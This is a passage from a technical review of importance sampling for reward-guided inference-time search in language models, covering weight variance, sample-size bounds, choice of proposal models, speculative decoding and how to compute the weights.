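In a run with eight guidance steps, completions are up to 448 tokens long after the first step but only 64 after the seventh. With a per-token χ² of 0.01, 1 + χ² over the whole completion is 86 for the longer completions and 1.9 for the shorter ones. With a per-token χ² of 0.05, it rises to 3·10^9 for the longer completions and 23 for the shorter ones. The energies are therefore least reliable in the early steps, when the choice of candidate determines which approach the answer takes.

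*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in long records of AI agents at work, where small discrepancies per token build up until the weights span several orders of magnitude and a few samples dominate the average. The usual remedy is to weight in stages, as in sequential Monte Carlo. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that the sampler updates the weights token by token. When the weights become too uneven, it duplicates the samples with large weights, drops those with small ones and resets the weights.

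ETS already selects its candidates in stages, but it also needs accurate energies to avoid the exponential time of choosing among whole answers. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that the time is polynomial in the number of reasoning steps T if the guiding value of each partial answer matches the average value of its one-step continuations to within an error of order 1/T. ETS-IS gets its guiding values from completions that run to the end of the answer, each with a single weight, so its energies reintroduce the exponential dependence on length. Zhu and Lu's condition is for fixed errors, though, whereas errors in the ETS-IS energies partly average out over the candidates.

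Re and colleagues reduce the variance without generating more text. When p_ref scores a completion, it computes probabilities for every possible next token as well as for the one that q chose. Their estimator builds up the quantity of interest token by token and replaces each sampled increment with its average over all possible next tokens. For quantities that are sums over tokens, such as entropy, this reduced the variance as much as drawing up to 17 times as many samples would. The gain was much smaller for the probability of an event, which is closer to an energy with a yes-or-no reward. A learned version of the method cut the variance of an existing importance sampling estimator by a median of 12%.

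### Sample-size theorems

Variance can overstate the number of samples required, because a few enormous weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a threshold that depends on the KL divergence instead. Their theorem applies directly to energies. Let v = p_tilt/q, so that the average of v over K completions from q is the estimated energy divided by the true one. Let D = KL(p_tilt ‖ q), which is the average of log v over completions from p_tilt. If K = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

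E|Ê/energy − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log v > D + t/2)

where P is the probability for a completion drawn from p_tilt. If instead K = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(Ê/energy ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(log v ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ)

By the second inequality, an estimate from far fewer than exp(D) samples is nearly always too low. Its average is still correct because very rare estimates are very large. For general importance sampling, Chatterjee and Diaconis obtain this lower bound from the worst possible function, the constant 1. An energy estimate is exactly this case when the target is p_tilt.

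The theorem gives a threshold for the sample size but is a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. Reducing the first term of the error bound, exp(−t/4), to 0.1 takes 10,000 · exp(D) completions, though Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best error bounds. As the sample size K grows, this term falls only as K^(−1/4), as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, whereas the error of an average with finite variance usually falls as K^(−1/2).

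The two measures can differ widely, as they do for repeated coin flips, one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples. Suppose the target distribution makes 512 binary choices at 55% to 45% and q makes them evenly. The average squared weight is about 160, as before, but exp(D) is only 13. If the per-token χ² is 0.05 instead of 0.01, the figures are 7·10^10 and about 400,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives the general relation exp(D) ≤ 1 + χ², where the right side is the average squared weight, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. This is because the KL divergence D averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the effect of rare large ones.

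Thirteen completions would still be too few. In this example, the logarithm of v typically varies by about 2.3 either side of its mean, so the threshold is spread over a factor of about ten in each direction. Beh and colleagues show that within this range the estimate converges if and only if v/K goes to zero for a typical completion from p_tilt. They prove this for the probability of an event, but the proof uses only the fact that v averages 1 under q, so it also covers energies. If K must exceed v for all but about 2% of completions from p_tilt, the example needs roughly 1,200 completions.

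*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses both measures. When the weights have a finite second moment, accuracy over the corresponding class of functions requires on the order of χ² samples; when the second moment is infinite, it requires on the order of exp(KL). The second moment is always finite for language models that give every token a positive probability and have a length limit, though it may be extremely large.

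*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) bounds both the bias and the mean squared error of self-normalised estimates. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error with K completions is at most 4ρ/K, where ρ = 1 + χ²(p_tilt ‖ q) when p_tilt is the target. This ρ is the same as κ in Cardoso and colleagues' bias bound. Candidate A has ρ = 4.2, so about 1,700 completions are enough to guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. Unlike the Chatterjee–Diaconis theorem, the mean squared error bound holds at every sample size without any condition on how the weights fluctuate.

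### The published guarantees at the settings used

Li and colleagues prove an error bound for each ETS-IS energy. Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R and that no weight exceeds L. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|energy − Ê| ≤ L · exp(R/λ) · √(log(2/δ)/(2K))

The paper's experiments use λ = 0.1, K = 3 and rewards of 0 or 1, so R = 1. At δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 17,000 · L, where L is at least 1 because the weights average 1. The energy lies between 1 and 22,026, so if L = 3, as for candidate A, the bound is more than twice the largest possible energy.

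The bound is loose partly because it uses only the largest weight, L. It requires K to grow with L², but the variance of a weighted term is at most L · E_ref[f²], which grows only linearly with L. For real completions, L is the largest ratio over all possible texts, so it could be very large even when nearly all weights are moderate.

Li and colleagues' main theorem uses this bound to set an upper limit on a total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. With K = 3 and λ = 0.1, the limit is above 1 for every possible L and any number of candidates, so the theorem gives no guarantee at these settings. Even in the most favourable case, where q is identical to p_ref, candidates are unlimited and every answer earns full reward, a run with eight guidance steps would need more than 1,000 completions per candidate to bring the limit below 1. The support for using ETS-IS with three completions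 therefore comes from its measured accuracy.

Guided Speculative Inference (GSI), the method in which Geuter and colleagues let the small model draft the reasoning steps themselves, has a guarantee of a different form. For rewards between 0 and 1, it brings KL(p_tilt ‖ output) to at most ε, before any fallback to the reference model, if the number of drafts satisfies

n ≥ [(χ²(p_ref ‖ q) + 1) · exp(2β) − 1] / (exp(ε) − 1)

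where β = 1/λ. Geuter and colleagues illustrate it with β = 1, χ² = 2 and ε = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 201. Their experiments use β = 20, and at that value the same formula gives about 6.7·10^18. They used at most 256 drafts, and they advise against choosing settings by this bound because it may not be tight.

Most of the excess comes from the last steps of the proof. An earlier line amounts to

KL(p_tilt ‖ output) ≤ log(1 + χ²(p_tilt ‖ q)/n)

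which is the bound for soft best-of-n with q in place of p_ref. To reach the published version, the proof sets every reward to its maximum in the numerator and replaces the average of exp(βr) in the denominator by 1, its value when every reward is zero. No reward can meet both conditions, and the mismatch produces the factor exp(2β). If a share s of the reference model's steps earn the full reward, keeping the denominator replaces exp(2β) with at most 1/s². For χ² = 2 and s = 0.5, about 105 drafts are then enough at any β. For s = 0.1, the number is about 2,800.

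### Measured divergence per reasoning step

Geuter and colleagues also estimated χ²(p_ref ‖ q) for their models. On 50 MATH500 problems, they drew 64 possible next steps from the small model at each reasoning step and averaged (w − 1)².

| Small and reference model | Mean χ² per step | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 1.48 | 109 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 3.91 | 155 |

With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the tighter bound requires about 85 drafts at the first pair's mean and about 180 at the second's. At the first pair's maximum, it requires about 4,200.

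These figures cover one reasoning step, whereas an ETS-IS weight covers everything up to the end of the answer. Answers had about 10 steps with Qwen2.5-Math and 25 with Qwen3. If the steps were independent and each had the mean χ², 1 + χ² for a whole answer would be about 9,000 for Qwen2.5-Math and 2·10^17 for Qwen3. This extrapolation is rough because a few extreme steps pull the means up. Li and colleagues also pair Qwen3-1.7B with the smaller Qwen3-8B, which may be a closer match. Still, moderate values per step are weak evidence that weights on whole completions will have manageable variance.

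The estimates could also be too low. The largest weights belong to text that is likely under p_ref but rare under q, so samples from q often miss it. Suppose p_ref takes a certain step 20% of the time and q takes it once in 1,000. The step's weight is 200, and the true χ² is about 40. A set of 64 draws from q misses this step 94% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.04. In most of the remaining cases the step appears once, and the estimate is about 620. The reported maximum of 109 could likewise come from a single weight of about 85 among 64 draws.

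Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by a variance computed from the same samples, and the warning also applies to the effective sample size. Drawing the test samples from p_ref avoids much of this problem, because 1 + χ² is also the average weight under the reference model. In the example, one reference draw in five would have the weight of 200.

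## Choosing the proposal model

A proposal model q must use the same tokens as the reference model p_ref and give positive probability to everything p_ref can write. Otherwise, the weights are wrong or undefined. For the substitution to save anything, q must also be close to the reward-tilted distribution p_tilt and take much less time to run than p_ref.

### Coverage and a shared tokeniser

The first requirement is called coverage. Language models give every token some positive probability, so coverage usually fails because of sampling settings such as top-k and top-p, which discard the less likely tokens at each position. If q discards a token that p_ref would keep, no completion from q will contain that token there, and the estimated energy converges to a value that is too low. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, 60% of p_ref's completions for candidate A are solved. If q can't produce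 half of those solved completions, the estimate converges to 0.3 · 7.39 + 0.4 = 2.62 instead of 4.83.

Completions that q never produces matter in proportion to their share of the energy. At λ = 0.1, candidate A's energy is about 13,216, to which its failed completions contribute only 0.4. A proposal model that never produced failed completions would violate coverage but barely change the energy estimate. In practice, q therefore needs to cover the completions that are likely under p_tilt.

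The proposal model q and the reference model p_ref must share a tokeniser because the weight compares their probabilities for the same sequence of tokens. If they split text differently, one can re-tokenise q's text for p_ref, but the probability of the text under either model is then a sum over all the ways of splitting it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by taking both models from the Qwen3 family, which shares one tokeniser.

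### Aiming at the tilted distribution

The ideal proposal is p_tilt, since one completion from it gives the exact energy. A small model that is unusually good at the task can therefore be a better proposal than one that imitates p_ref, including its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can make a small model better at the task. As a baseline for ETS, Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.2% to 52.8%, compared with 60.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Some of the gain may come from the evaluation, which always took the trained model's most likely token. If every problem had the average success rate and the small and large models worded their solutions alike, replacing one completion from Qwen3-8B would take about 2.5 completions from the original small model or 1.3 from the trained one. ETS-IS used the original as its proposal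 model, so it is unknown whether the trained one would have done better. It might have done worse on the GPQA science questions, where training lowered accuracy from 29.8% to 25.3%.

Training for reward can also narrow a model's output. The earlier variance formula is (1 + χ²_solved)/s_q − 1, where χ²_solved reflects how differently the two models write their solutions. Raising q's success rate s_q from 20% to 50% therefore lowers the variance only if 1 + χ²_solved grows by a factor of less than 2.5. It could easily grow by more if a small model learns one reliable style of solution and stops using others that p_ref often uses.

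Fitting q to samples from p_tilt is a more suitable training objective. One can approximate these samples by drawing answers from p_ref on training problems and keeping mostly those with a high reward. Maximising their likelihood under q minimises KL(p_tilt ‖ q), the quantity that sets Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size threshold. This objective heavily penalises q for assigning too little probability to any solution that p_tilt favours, so it counteracts the narrowing.

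### Four kinds of proposal model

| Proposal model | Source of the speedup | Fit to p_ref or p_tilt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Fewer parameters | Same family, but often a lower success rate | Weights can vary widely |
| Model distilled for the purpose | Fewer parameters | Training can aim at p_ref or p_tilt | Needs training for each reference model |
| Quantised copy of p_ref | Fewer bits per parameter | Very close to p_ref | Speedup may vanish in large batches |
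| p_ref with approximate caching | Reuse of earlier calculations | Close to p_ref | Depends on the type of model |

The first two overlap. A distilled model is trained to reproduce a larger model's output, and Li and colleagues describe the small Qwen3 models as distilled. They use Qwen3-1.7B as the proposal model for Qwen3-8B. They use no proposal model for Qwen3-1.7B itself because it is already fast, and they judged that computing the probabilities for the weights would take more time than a smaller model could save.

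A quantised copy of p_ref stores each parameter with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. It keeps the tokeniser and most of the behaviour of p_ref, so its weights should be much closer to 1 than a sibling's, but their deviations from 1 still accumulate over a long text. Suppose the copy has a χ² of 0.001 per token and solves problems as often as p_ref. Over a 448-token completion, 1 + χ² is then about 1.6. For candidate A at λ = 0.1, it would take 2.4 completions from the copy to match one from p_ref, so the copy would have to be more than 2.4 times as fast, including scoring. With 64-token completions, it would take only 1.2 completions from the copy.

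Li and colleagues rejected quantisation because it did not speed up individual operations at the scale of their runs. A likely reason is that ETS generates dozens of texts at once, which already share each fetch of the parameters, so smaller parameters save less time.

No suitable small model was available for LLaDA, so Fast-dLLM, an acceleration method, serves as the proposal. LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over many passes, in an order that depends on its own predictions. Each pass normally recalculates the whole sequence, because a token can depend on text on both sides of it. Fast-dLLM reuses stored calculations from earlier passes where they have changed little. It also fills in several tokens at once when the model is confident enough of them, which makes the proposal's probabilities harder to calculate.

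### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also has a cheap model write text for a large one to check, but it needs no importance weights because its output follows p_ref exactly. As *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) describes it, the cheap model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in parallel. The standard rule accepts a drafted token v with probability

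min(1, p_ref(v)/q(v))

At the first rejection, speculative decoding discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token v with probability proportional to max(0, p_ref(v) − q(v)). The chance of drafting and accepting v is min(q(v), p_ref(v)). The chance of getting v through a rejection is max(0, p_ref(v) − q(v)), because the chance of rejection cancels the replacement distribution's normalising constant. These two chances add up to p_ref(v).

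Each completion is therefore as informative as an ordinary one from p_ref. Disagreement between the models slows sampling instead of reducing accuracy, and the extra time grows much more slowly with length than 1 + χ² does for importance weights. In the earlier example, p_ref splits two words 61% to 39% and q splits them evenly, so the rule accepts 89% of the drafted tokens. With four-token drafts, each pass of the reference model yields 4.0 tokens on average, however long the text is. With importance weights, the same disagreement gives 1 + χ² of about 3·10^9 over 448 tokens.

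The two methods also call for different proposal models. Speculative decoding works best when the proposal model closely imitates p_ref, because any departure from p_ref lowers the acceptance rate, even if it leads to better answers. Importance sampling can benefit from a proposal model that is better at the task than p_ref.

Speculative decoding's weakness is that it depends on spare computing capacity. Checking extra tokens takes little time only while the processor is mostly waiting for parameters, and *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) explains that larger batches reduce this waiting. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds that the speedup reaches its upper limit when the method has used all the idle capacity.

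Most evaluations use a batch size of 1, according to *An Interpretable Latency Model*, and results for larger batches vary. Several recent measurements use EAGLE, which trains a small drafting module for a particular large model, or its later version, EAGLE-3. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3's speedup with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K falls from 1.93 times at a batch size of 1 to 1.14 times at 16. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) finds a gentler decline for EAGLE on the same model and problems, from 1.73 times at a batch size of 1 to 1.21 times at 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) finds a speedup of over 2.5 times with Qwen3-8B on programming problems at a batch size of 1, but speculative decoding is slower than ordinary generation at batch sizes above 32.

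ETS-IS typically runs 45 completions at a time for one problem (M = 15, K = 3). At that batch size, going by these figures, speculative decoding might cut generation time by a fifth or might slow it down. It could still help towards the end of a guidance step, when only a few long completions are still running.

Li and colleagues give a more practical reason for not using EAGLE-3: it did not work with their batching. EAGLE-3 drafts a tree of alternative continuations, and checking a tree requires a special form of attention. EAGLE-3 also depended on the vLLM serving system. The tree may be unnecessary, since *Speculative Decoding* finds that tree methods have only a slight advantage at batch size 1 and lose it quickly as the batch grows. In the same tests, using a separate small model as the drafter for Qwen3-8B was consistently slower than EAGLE-3, and sometimes slower than a training-free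 method that drafts by matching repeated word sequences.

Newer methods are faster still. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost 5 times over ordinary generation, and 30% over the strongest speculative baselines, but again with the largest gains in small batches. The method in *Margins, Not Windows* keeps a speedup of 2.66 times on HumanEval at a batch size of 16, but only 1.26 times on GSM8K. This method is lossy because it accepts some tokens that the exact rule would reject. Its output no longer follows p_ref, so unbiased energies would again require importance weights.

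ETS-IS relies on the same idle capacity, because p_ref must score every token that q generates. Going by parameter counts, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B together do about 21% more arithmetic per token than Qwen3-8B alone. Once the batch is large enough to keep the processor fully busy, neither method can save time on a completion of the same length.

### Proposals in particle methods

The literature on particle methods treats the choice of proposal more generally. Zhu and Lu analyse a sampler that extends a population of partial answers, or particles, one reasoning step at a time. After each step it reweights the particles by

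(p_ref(step)/q(step)) · (new guiding value / old guiding value)

where the guiding value estimates how well a partial answer will end, as the energy does. Let L_q be the smallest number such that neither this weight nor its inverse ever exceeds L_q. If the answer has T steps and ε is the relative error of the guiding values, then

N ≥ L_q⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles are enough to bring the output within a total variation distance of δ from the target.

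With eight steps, exact guiding values and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 2,560 particles for L_q = 2 and about 29,000 for L_q = 3. A worst-case proof shows that these numbers are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. If a step doubles the guiding value and q is twice as likely as p_ref to generate that step, the two ratios cancel and the weight is 1. A proposal model can therefore have a smaller L_q than p_ref itself, provided that it shifts probability towards higher reward.

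Cancellation is complete only when the proposal is proportional to p_ref times the new guiding value. One particle is then enough if the guiding values are exact. However, this optimal proposal is hard to sample from, and its weights are hard to calculate. Zhu and Lu approximate it by rejection sampling and use further samples to estimate the average guiding value of the possible next steps. If L bounds the change in the guiding value at one step, the total time is of order ε · L · T⁵/δ³, compared with L⁶ · T²/δ when p_ref is the proposal, ignoring constants and logarithms. The optimal proposal is therefore worthwhile when a single step can change the guiding value greatly, but wasteful when answers are long or the required accuracy is high.

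Similarly, in ETS-IS, a proposal closer to p_tilt reduces the number of completions needed but may take more effort to build and run.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (Ou, Pani and Li, 2025) derives the corresponding optimum for diffusion models of text and other discrete data. At each pass, the weights vary least when the proposal is the model's own distribution over the next state multiplied by the exponential of that state's reward. Normalising this proposal exactly would require evaluating the reward of every possible next state, so the paper develops two approximations.

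The first treats the reward as a smooth function and uses its gradient at the current state to estimate its value at nearby states. This takes one evaluation and one derivative, but it doesn't work for rewards that have no useful gradient, such as a check of the final answer or the majority vote in ETS.

The second approach trains a network to be the proposal. Training minimises the variance of the log weights at a given pass, which is zero under the ideal proposal because all the weights are equal. The training samples can come from any distribution that covers the same states, not only from the network being trained. The trained proposal needs one network evaluation per pass.

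Ou and colleagues tested both proposals on small synthetic problems, including black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The learned proposal, combined with weighting and resampling, earned the highest rewards and came closest to the target distribution. Both proposals did worse without the weights, so even the learned one needed the correction. The learned proposal also produced less varied samples, which they attribute to over-optimising the reward. The same loss of variety could make a reward-trained language model a poor proposal.

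### Several proposal models at once

A single small model may lack some of the solutions that p_ref would write, but a group of them may cover more. In *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, Rowan and Khisti apply this idea to GSI, in which small models draft the reasoning steps. Draft x_i comes from model q_i, and its weight is

m_i(x_i) · p_ref(x_i) · exp(r/λ) / q_i(x_i)

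The factors m_i divide the weight of each text among the n drafts. They must add up to 1 for every text that p_ref can produce, and m_i must be zero wherever q_i is zero. Coverage then only requires that at least one of the proposal models can produce each of these texts.

The simplest choice is the uniform one, m_i = 1/n. It needs no extra calculation, but it is valid only if every model covers p_ref on its own. The alternative is the balance heuristic, which makes m_i proportional to q_i(x). The q_i in the weight then cancels, leaving

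p_ref(x) · exp(r/λ) / ψ(x)

where ψ is the average of the n proposal distributions. Each draft has the weight it would have had if it had come from the mixture of all the models. The price is that every model must score every draft.

The balance heuristic minimises Rowan and Khisti's bound on the KL divergence from p_tilt. The m_i enter the bound only through

Σ_x Σ_i m_i(x)² · p_ref(x)² / q_i(x)

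For any one text, this means minimising Σ m_i²/q_i while the m_i add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little responsibility from one model to another doesn't change the sum, so m_i/q_i must be the same for every model. The proof assumes the same number of drafts from each model, but listing a model more than once gives it a larger share. Rowan and Khisti stress that minimising the bound does not necessarily minimise the divergence.

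A two-model example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose p_ref solves a problem with algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half. One small model uses algebra 90% of the time, and the other uses a diagram 90% of the time. When the first model uses a diagram, the uniform scheme uses the ratio 0.5/0.1 = 5. The mixture of the two models uses each method half the time, as p_ref does, so every ratio is 1 under the balance heuristic. The second row of the table replaces this pair with one model that matches p_ref and another that uses a diagram only once in 1,000 attempts.

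| Pair of models | χ², first alone | χ², second alone | χ², uniform weights | χ², balance heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 |
| One good, one poor | 0 | 249 | 125 | 0.33 |

In the second row, adding the poor model does limited harm under the balance heuristic. With two models in equal shares, ψ is always at least half of either model's probability, so 1 + χ² for the mixture is at most twice its value for the better model. Uniform weights have no such bound. If the first model never drew a diagram and the second never used algebra, uniform weights would also make the estimated energy half its correct value, while the balance heuristic would still be exact.

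The same weights would work for the completions in ETS-IS. With K = 3, each of three small models could write one completion per candidate, and averaging the weighted rewards would give an unbiased estimate of the energy. But the benefit shrinks over long texts because each completion comes from a single model. Suppose the choice between algebra and a diagram came up ten times in one solution. Solutions that alternate between the two methods would be unlikely under both models, and 1 + χ² would be about 27,000 for either model alone and 57 for the mixture.

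Rowan and Khisti also consider drawing more drafts from the better-suited models. Finding the best shares is a convex optimisation problem, but it requires computing a χ² over all possible texts, and the best shares change from one reasoning step to the next. Equal shares also suit models that run in parallel, because the model with the largest batch usually finishes last.

The experiment uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the reference model. The three drafters come from the same family and have 1.5 billion parameters each. One is tuned for maths, one for code and one for following instructions. The baseline is GSI drawing the same total number of drafts from the maths drafter alone. Each method was tested on 100 questions from MATH-500 and 100 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, with 3 to 192 drafts per reasoning step.

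Averaged over the seven draft counts, GSI answered 45.1% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, uniform weighting 44.4% and the balance heuristic 45.3%. On MATH-500, GSI averaged 87.4%, uniform weighting 84.0% and the balance heuristic 85.9%. With 100 questions, a single result near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, and one near 87% about 3 points, so differences of a few points are within sampling error. On MMLU-Pro, the balance heuristic beat GSI by 8 points with 48 drafts and trailed it by 8 points with 192 drafts. The methods were therefore roughly equally accurate in this experiment, even though only a third of the drafts came from the maths specialist. However, the balance heuristic consistently achieved a higher tilted reward than uniform weighting on MMLU-Pro, in line with the theory.

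Rowan and Khisti found that the balance heuristic took 3% to 10% longer per reasoning step than GSI with 96 and 192 drafts. Some of that difference is probably noise or the overhead of running three models, since uniform weighting, which needs no extra scoring, ranged from 6% faster than GSI to 7% slower. Each of the three drafters ran on its own processor, so the approach also takes more memory than a single proposal model.

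## Computing the weights

For models that generate text from left to right, the two probabilities in an importance weight are easy to compute. But several common sampling settings change these probabilities without any visible error, which biases the energies despite the weighting. Diffusion models are harder because the probability of a finished text has no simple formula.

### From log-probabilities to energies

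As Geuter and colleagues point out, the proposal model computes each token's probability in order to sample it, so storing the logarithm adds no work. The procedure for ETS-IS has five steps:

1. While q writes a completion, store log q for every token it chooses.
2. Run p_ref once over the prompt, the candidate and the completion, and read off log p_ref for the same tokens. The prediction for each token comes from the position before it, so the first one comes from the candidate's last token.
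3. Add up log p_ref − log q over the completion only, including the marker that ends the text. The total is log w.
4. Add r/λ.
5. Combine the K totals into a log energy for each candidate, and turn the log energies into selection probabilities.

The K completions of a candidate all follow the same prompt and candidate text, so p_ref can process that text once and reuse the result. Memory can be a problem, because p_ref produces a score for every entry in its vocabulary at every position. For 45 completions of 448 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, these scores take up about 12 gigabytes in single precision. Processing the text in pieces and keeping only the chosen tokens' log-probabilities avoids storing all the scores at once.

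Suppose a candidate ends just before its conclusion, and q completes it with "So it is 7" and the end marker.

| Token | q | p_ref | log p_ref − log q |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| it | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | 1.40 |

The weight is exp(1.40) ≈ 4.05. Most of it comes from the 7, which is much more likely under p_ref than under the proposal model. Leaving out the end marker would lower the weight to 2.70.

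If the answer earns a reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, this completion's total is 1.40 + 10 = 11.40. Suppose the candidate's other two completions have totals of 8.50 (correct, with a log weight of −1.50) and −0.30 (wrong, with a log weight of −0.30). To average their exponentials safely, subtract the largest total first and add it back at the end:

log Ê = 11.40 + log(1 + exp(−2.90) + exp(−11.70)) − log 3 ≈ 10.35

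Subtracting the largest log energy in the same way gives the selection probabilities. If the only other candidate has a log energy of 9.35, this candidate has a 73% chance of being selected.

Working in logarithms prevents numbers from becoming too small or too large to store. If the tokens of a 448-token completion have a typical probability of 0.7, the completion has a probability of about 4·10^−70, which single precision rounds to zero. Sums can also be too large for half precision, whose largest number is 65,504. Three correct completions with weights of 1 exceed that limit, because each contributes about 22,026 for a total of 66,079.

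### Settings that change the probabilities

Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and renormalises. Some software reports log-probabilities from before this adjustment, but the weight must be computed from the adjusted ones for both models. With Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues ran ETS-IS at a temperature of 0.7 on MATH500, 1.5 on GSM8K and 0.25 on HumanEval and GPQA, so the adjustment was often large.

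Suppose that at temperature 1, p_ref gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and q gives them 80% and 20%. The unadjusted weight for the less likely word is 0.5. At t = 0.25, both models nearly always produce the other word, and the correct weight for the less likely word falls to 0.04. With the unadjusted weights, the average weight per token is 1.12 instead of 1, and the product over 20 such tokens averages about 10. This inflation depends on how many uncertain tokens remain, so it favours some candidates over others and doesn't cancel at selection as a shared factor would.

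Top-p and top-k sampling renormalise the probabilities of the tokens they keep. If truncation keeps 99% of q's probability at a typical token and the software stores the log-probabilities from before truncation, each token's weight is too large by a factor of 1/0.99. Over 448 tokens the error grows to a factor of 90, which is 4.4 times the error for a 300-token completion.

Storing the right log-probabilities fixes that error but doesn't restore the discarded text. If p_ref puts 0.5% of its probability at each position on tokens that q has discarded, q can generate only 11% of p_ref's 448-token completions. It is therefore safest to sample with temperature alone.

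If p_ref itself samples the candidates with top-p, its scoring pass must apply the same cut-off. A completion containing a token outside the cut-off then has a weight of zero.

**Tokenisation.** Two models with the same tokeniser can still score different tokens if the software converts q's output to text and then tokenises it again. q may have written a word as two tokens where the tokeniser would use one. ETS makes such errors more likely because it cuts the answer at fixed token counts. In Li and colleagues' house-price example, one candidate stops after "$80" and the next stretch begins with ",000", so re-tokenising the joined text could merge tokens across the cut. Passing token IDs from one model to the other avoids this. The two models must also receive the same prompt, including any hidden formatting that switches a reasoning mode on or off.

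A completion that reaches the length limit has no end marker, so its weight covers only the tokens sampled from q. This is correct if the same limit applies to p_ref, because the unfinished text is then one of the possible outcomes, usually with a reward of zero. Dropping unfinished completions from the average would bias the energy, which would no longer reflect how often a candidate reaches the limit.

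Correct weights estimate the energy under the token limit, which may differ from the energy without one. When Li and colleagues raised the limit for Qwen3-8B on MATH500 from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model's own accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.2%, and that of ETS-IS rose from 66.2% to 75.0%. At 512 tokens, a candidate could therefore have a low energy just because it led to a longer solution. On HumanEval, however, the accuracy of ETS-IS fell from 68.9% to 60.4% with the same change.

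Computing the weights with p_ref as its own proposal model reveals many of these mistakes, because every weight should then be 1. This test misses errors that affect both models equally, such as reading both sets of log-probabilities from before the temperature adjustment.

### Disagreement between engines

Even with the right settings, the weights in this test may not be exactly 1. The result of adding floating-point numbers depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the software, processor and batch size. Language models also often run in 16-bit formats, which keep only a few significant digits. The program that generates text and the program that scores it may therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same model.

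The weight should divide by the probability with which q sampled the text, so q's log-probabilities should come from the engine that generated it. Recomputing them in another engine puts an error into the weight. A consistent discrepancy in p_ref is less serious, because the weights are then exact for a slightly different reference model.

Li and colleagues' released code runs on the Transformers library and, since May 2026, on vLLM, a faster serving engine. They don't report how closely the two agree, so the error sizes below are assumptions. If each token's log-probability has an independent error of about 0.01, the errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.21 over 448 tokens, which changes a typical weight by around a fifth. Independent errors of 0.05 would change it by a factor of nearly three. Errors in a consistent direction don't cancel, so an error of just 0.001 per token changes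 the weight by a factor of 1.6 over the same length.

These errors matter only if they are large relative to the real differences between the models. When χ² is 0.01 per token, the log ratio for one token has a variance of about 0.01. An engine error of 0.01 has a variance of 0.0001, a hundredth of that, so it would hardly matter for a small sibling model. Engine errors could matter for a quantised copy of p_ref, whose χ² might be 0.001 per token. An error of 0.03 would then be about as large as the difference the weights are meant to correct. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when one engine generates the text and another computes the training updates, and some systems respond by truncating the weights.

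### Diffusion language models

The procedure relies on the text having been written in a known order. A left-to-right model has only one way to produce a given sequence of tokens, so the sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model such as LLaDA can fill in the same text in many orders. The probability of the finished text is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

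p(x) = Σ over paths of (product of the step probabilities along the path)

Filling a block of eight tokens one at a time allows 40,320 orders, and a block of 32 allows about 2.6·10^35. Li and colleagues used both block lengths for LLaDA. In the version they describe, each pass fills a fixed number of positions, those where the model's predictions have the highest probability, so the order is not uniformly random.

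*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, by Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), gives the usual training objective for these models, which is a bound on the log-probability of a text. Subtracting one model's bound from the other's gives an estimate of the log weight, but the errors in the two bounds may not cancel. If the bound is 3 too low for p_ref and 2 too low for q, the estimated weight is only 37% of the correct one. *GDSD*, a training method for diffusion language models, avoids likelihood ratios built from such bounds because they may be biased. *DiFFPO*, by Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025), instead trains surrogate models that approximate the diffusion model and have more tractable likelihoods. Surrogates help in training, but weights computed from them would be exact only for the surrogates.

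Filling several positions in the same pass also complicates the weights. Suppose a two-word answer should be "Monday morning" or "Friday evening", each half the time. A model that fills one word and then uses it to predict the other can reproduce these probabilities. If it fills both words in the same pass, it draws them independently, and each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, including "Monday evening". The correct weights are 2 for the two sensible answers and 0 for the mixtures. Both samplers use the same network and get the same predictions for the fully masked answer, so the weights depend on how each sampler uses the predictions as well as on the predictions themselves.

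### Fast-dLLM as the proposal

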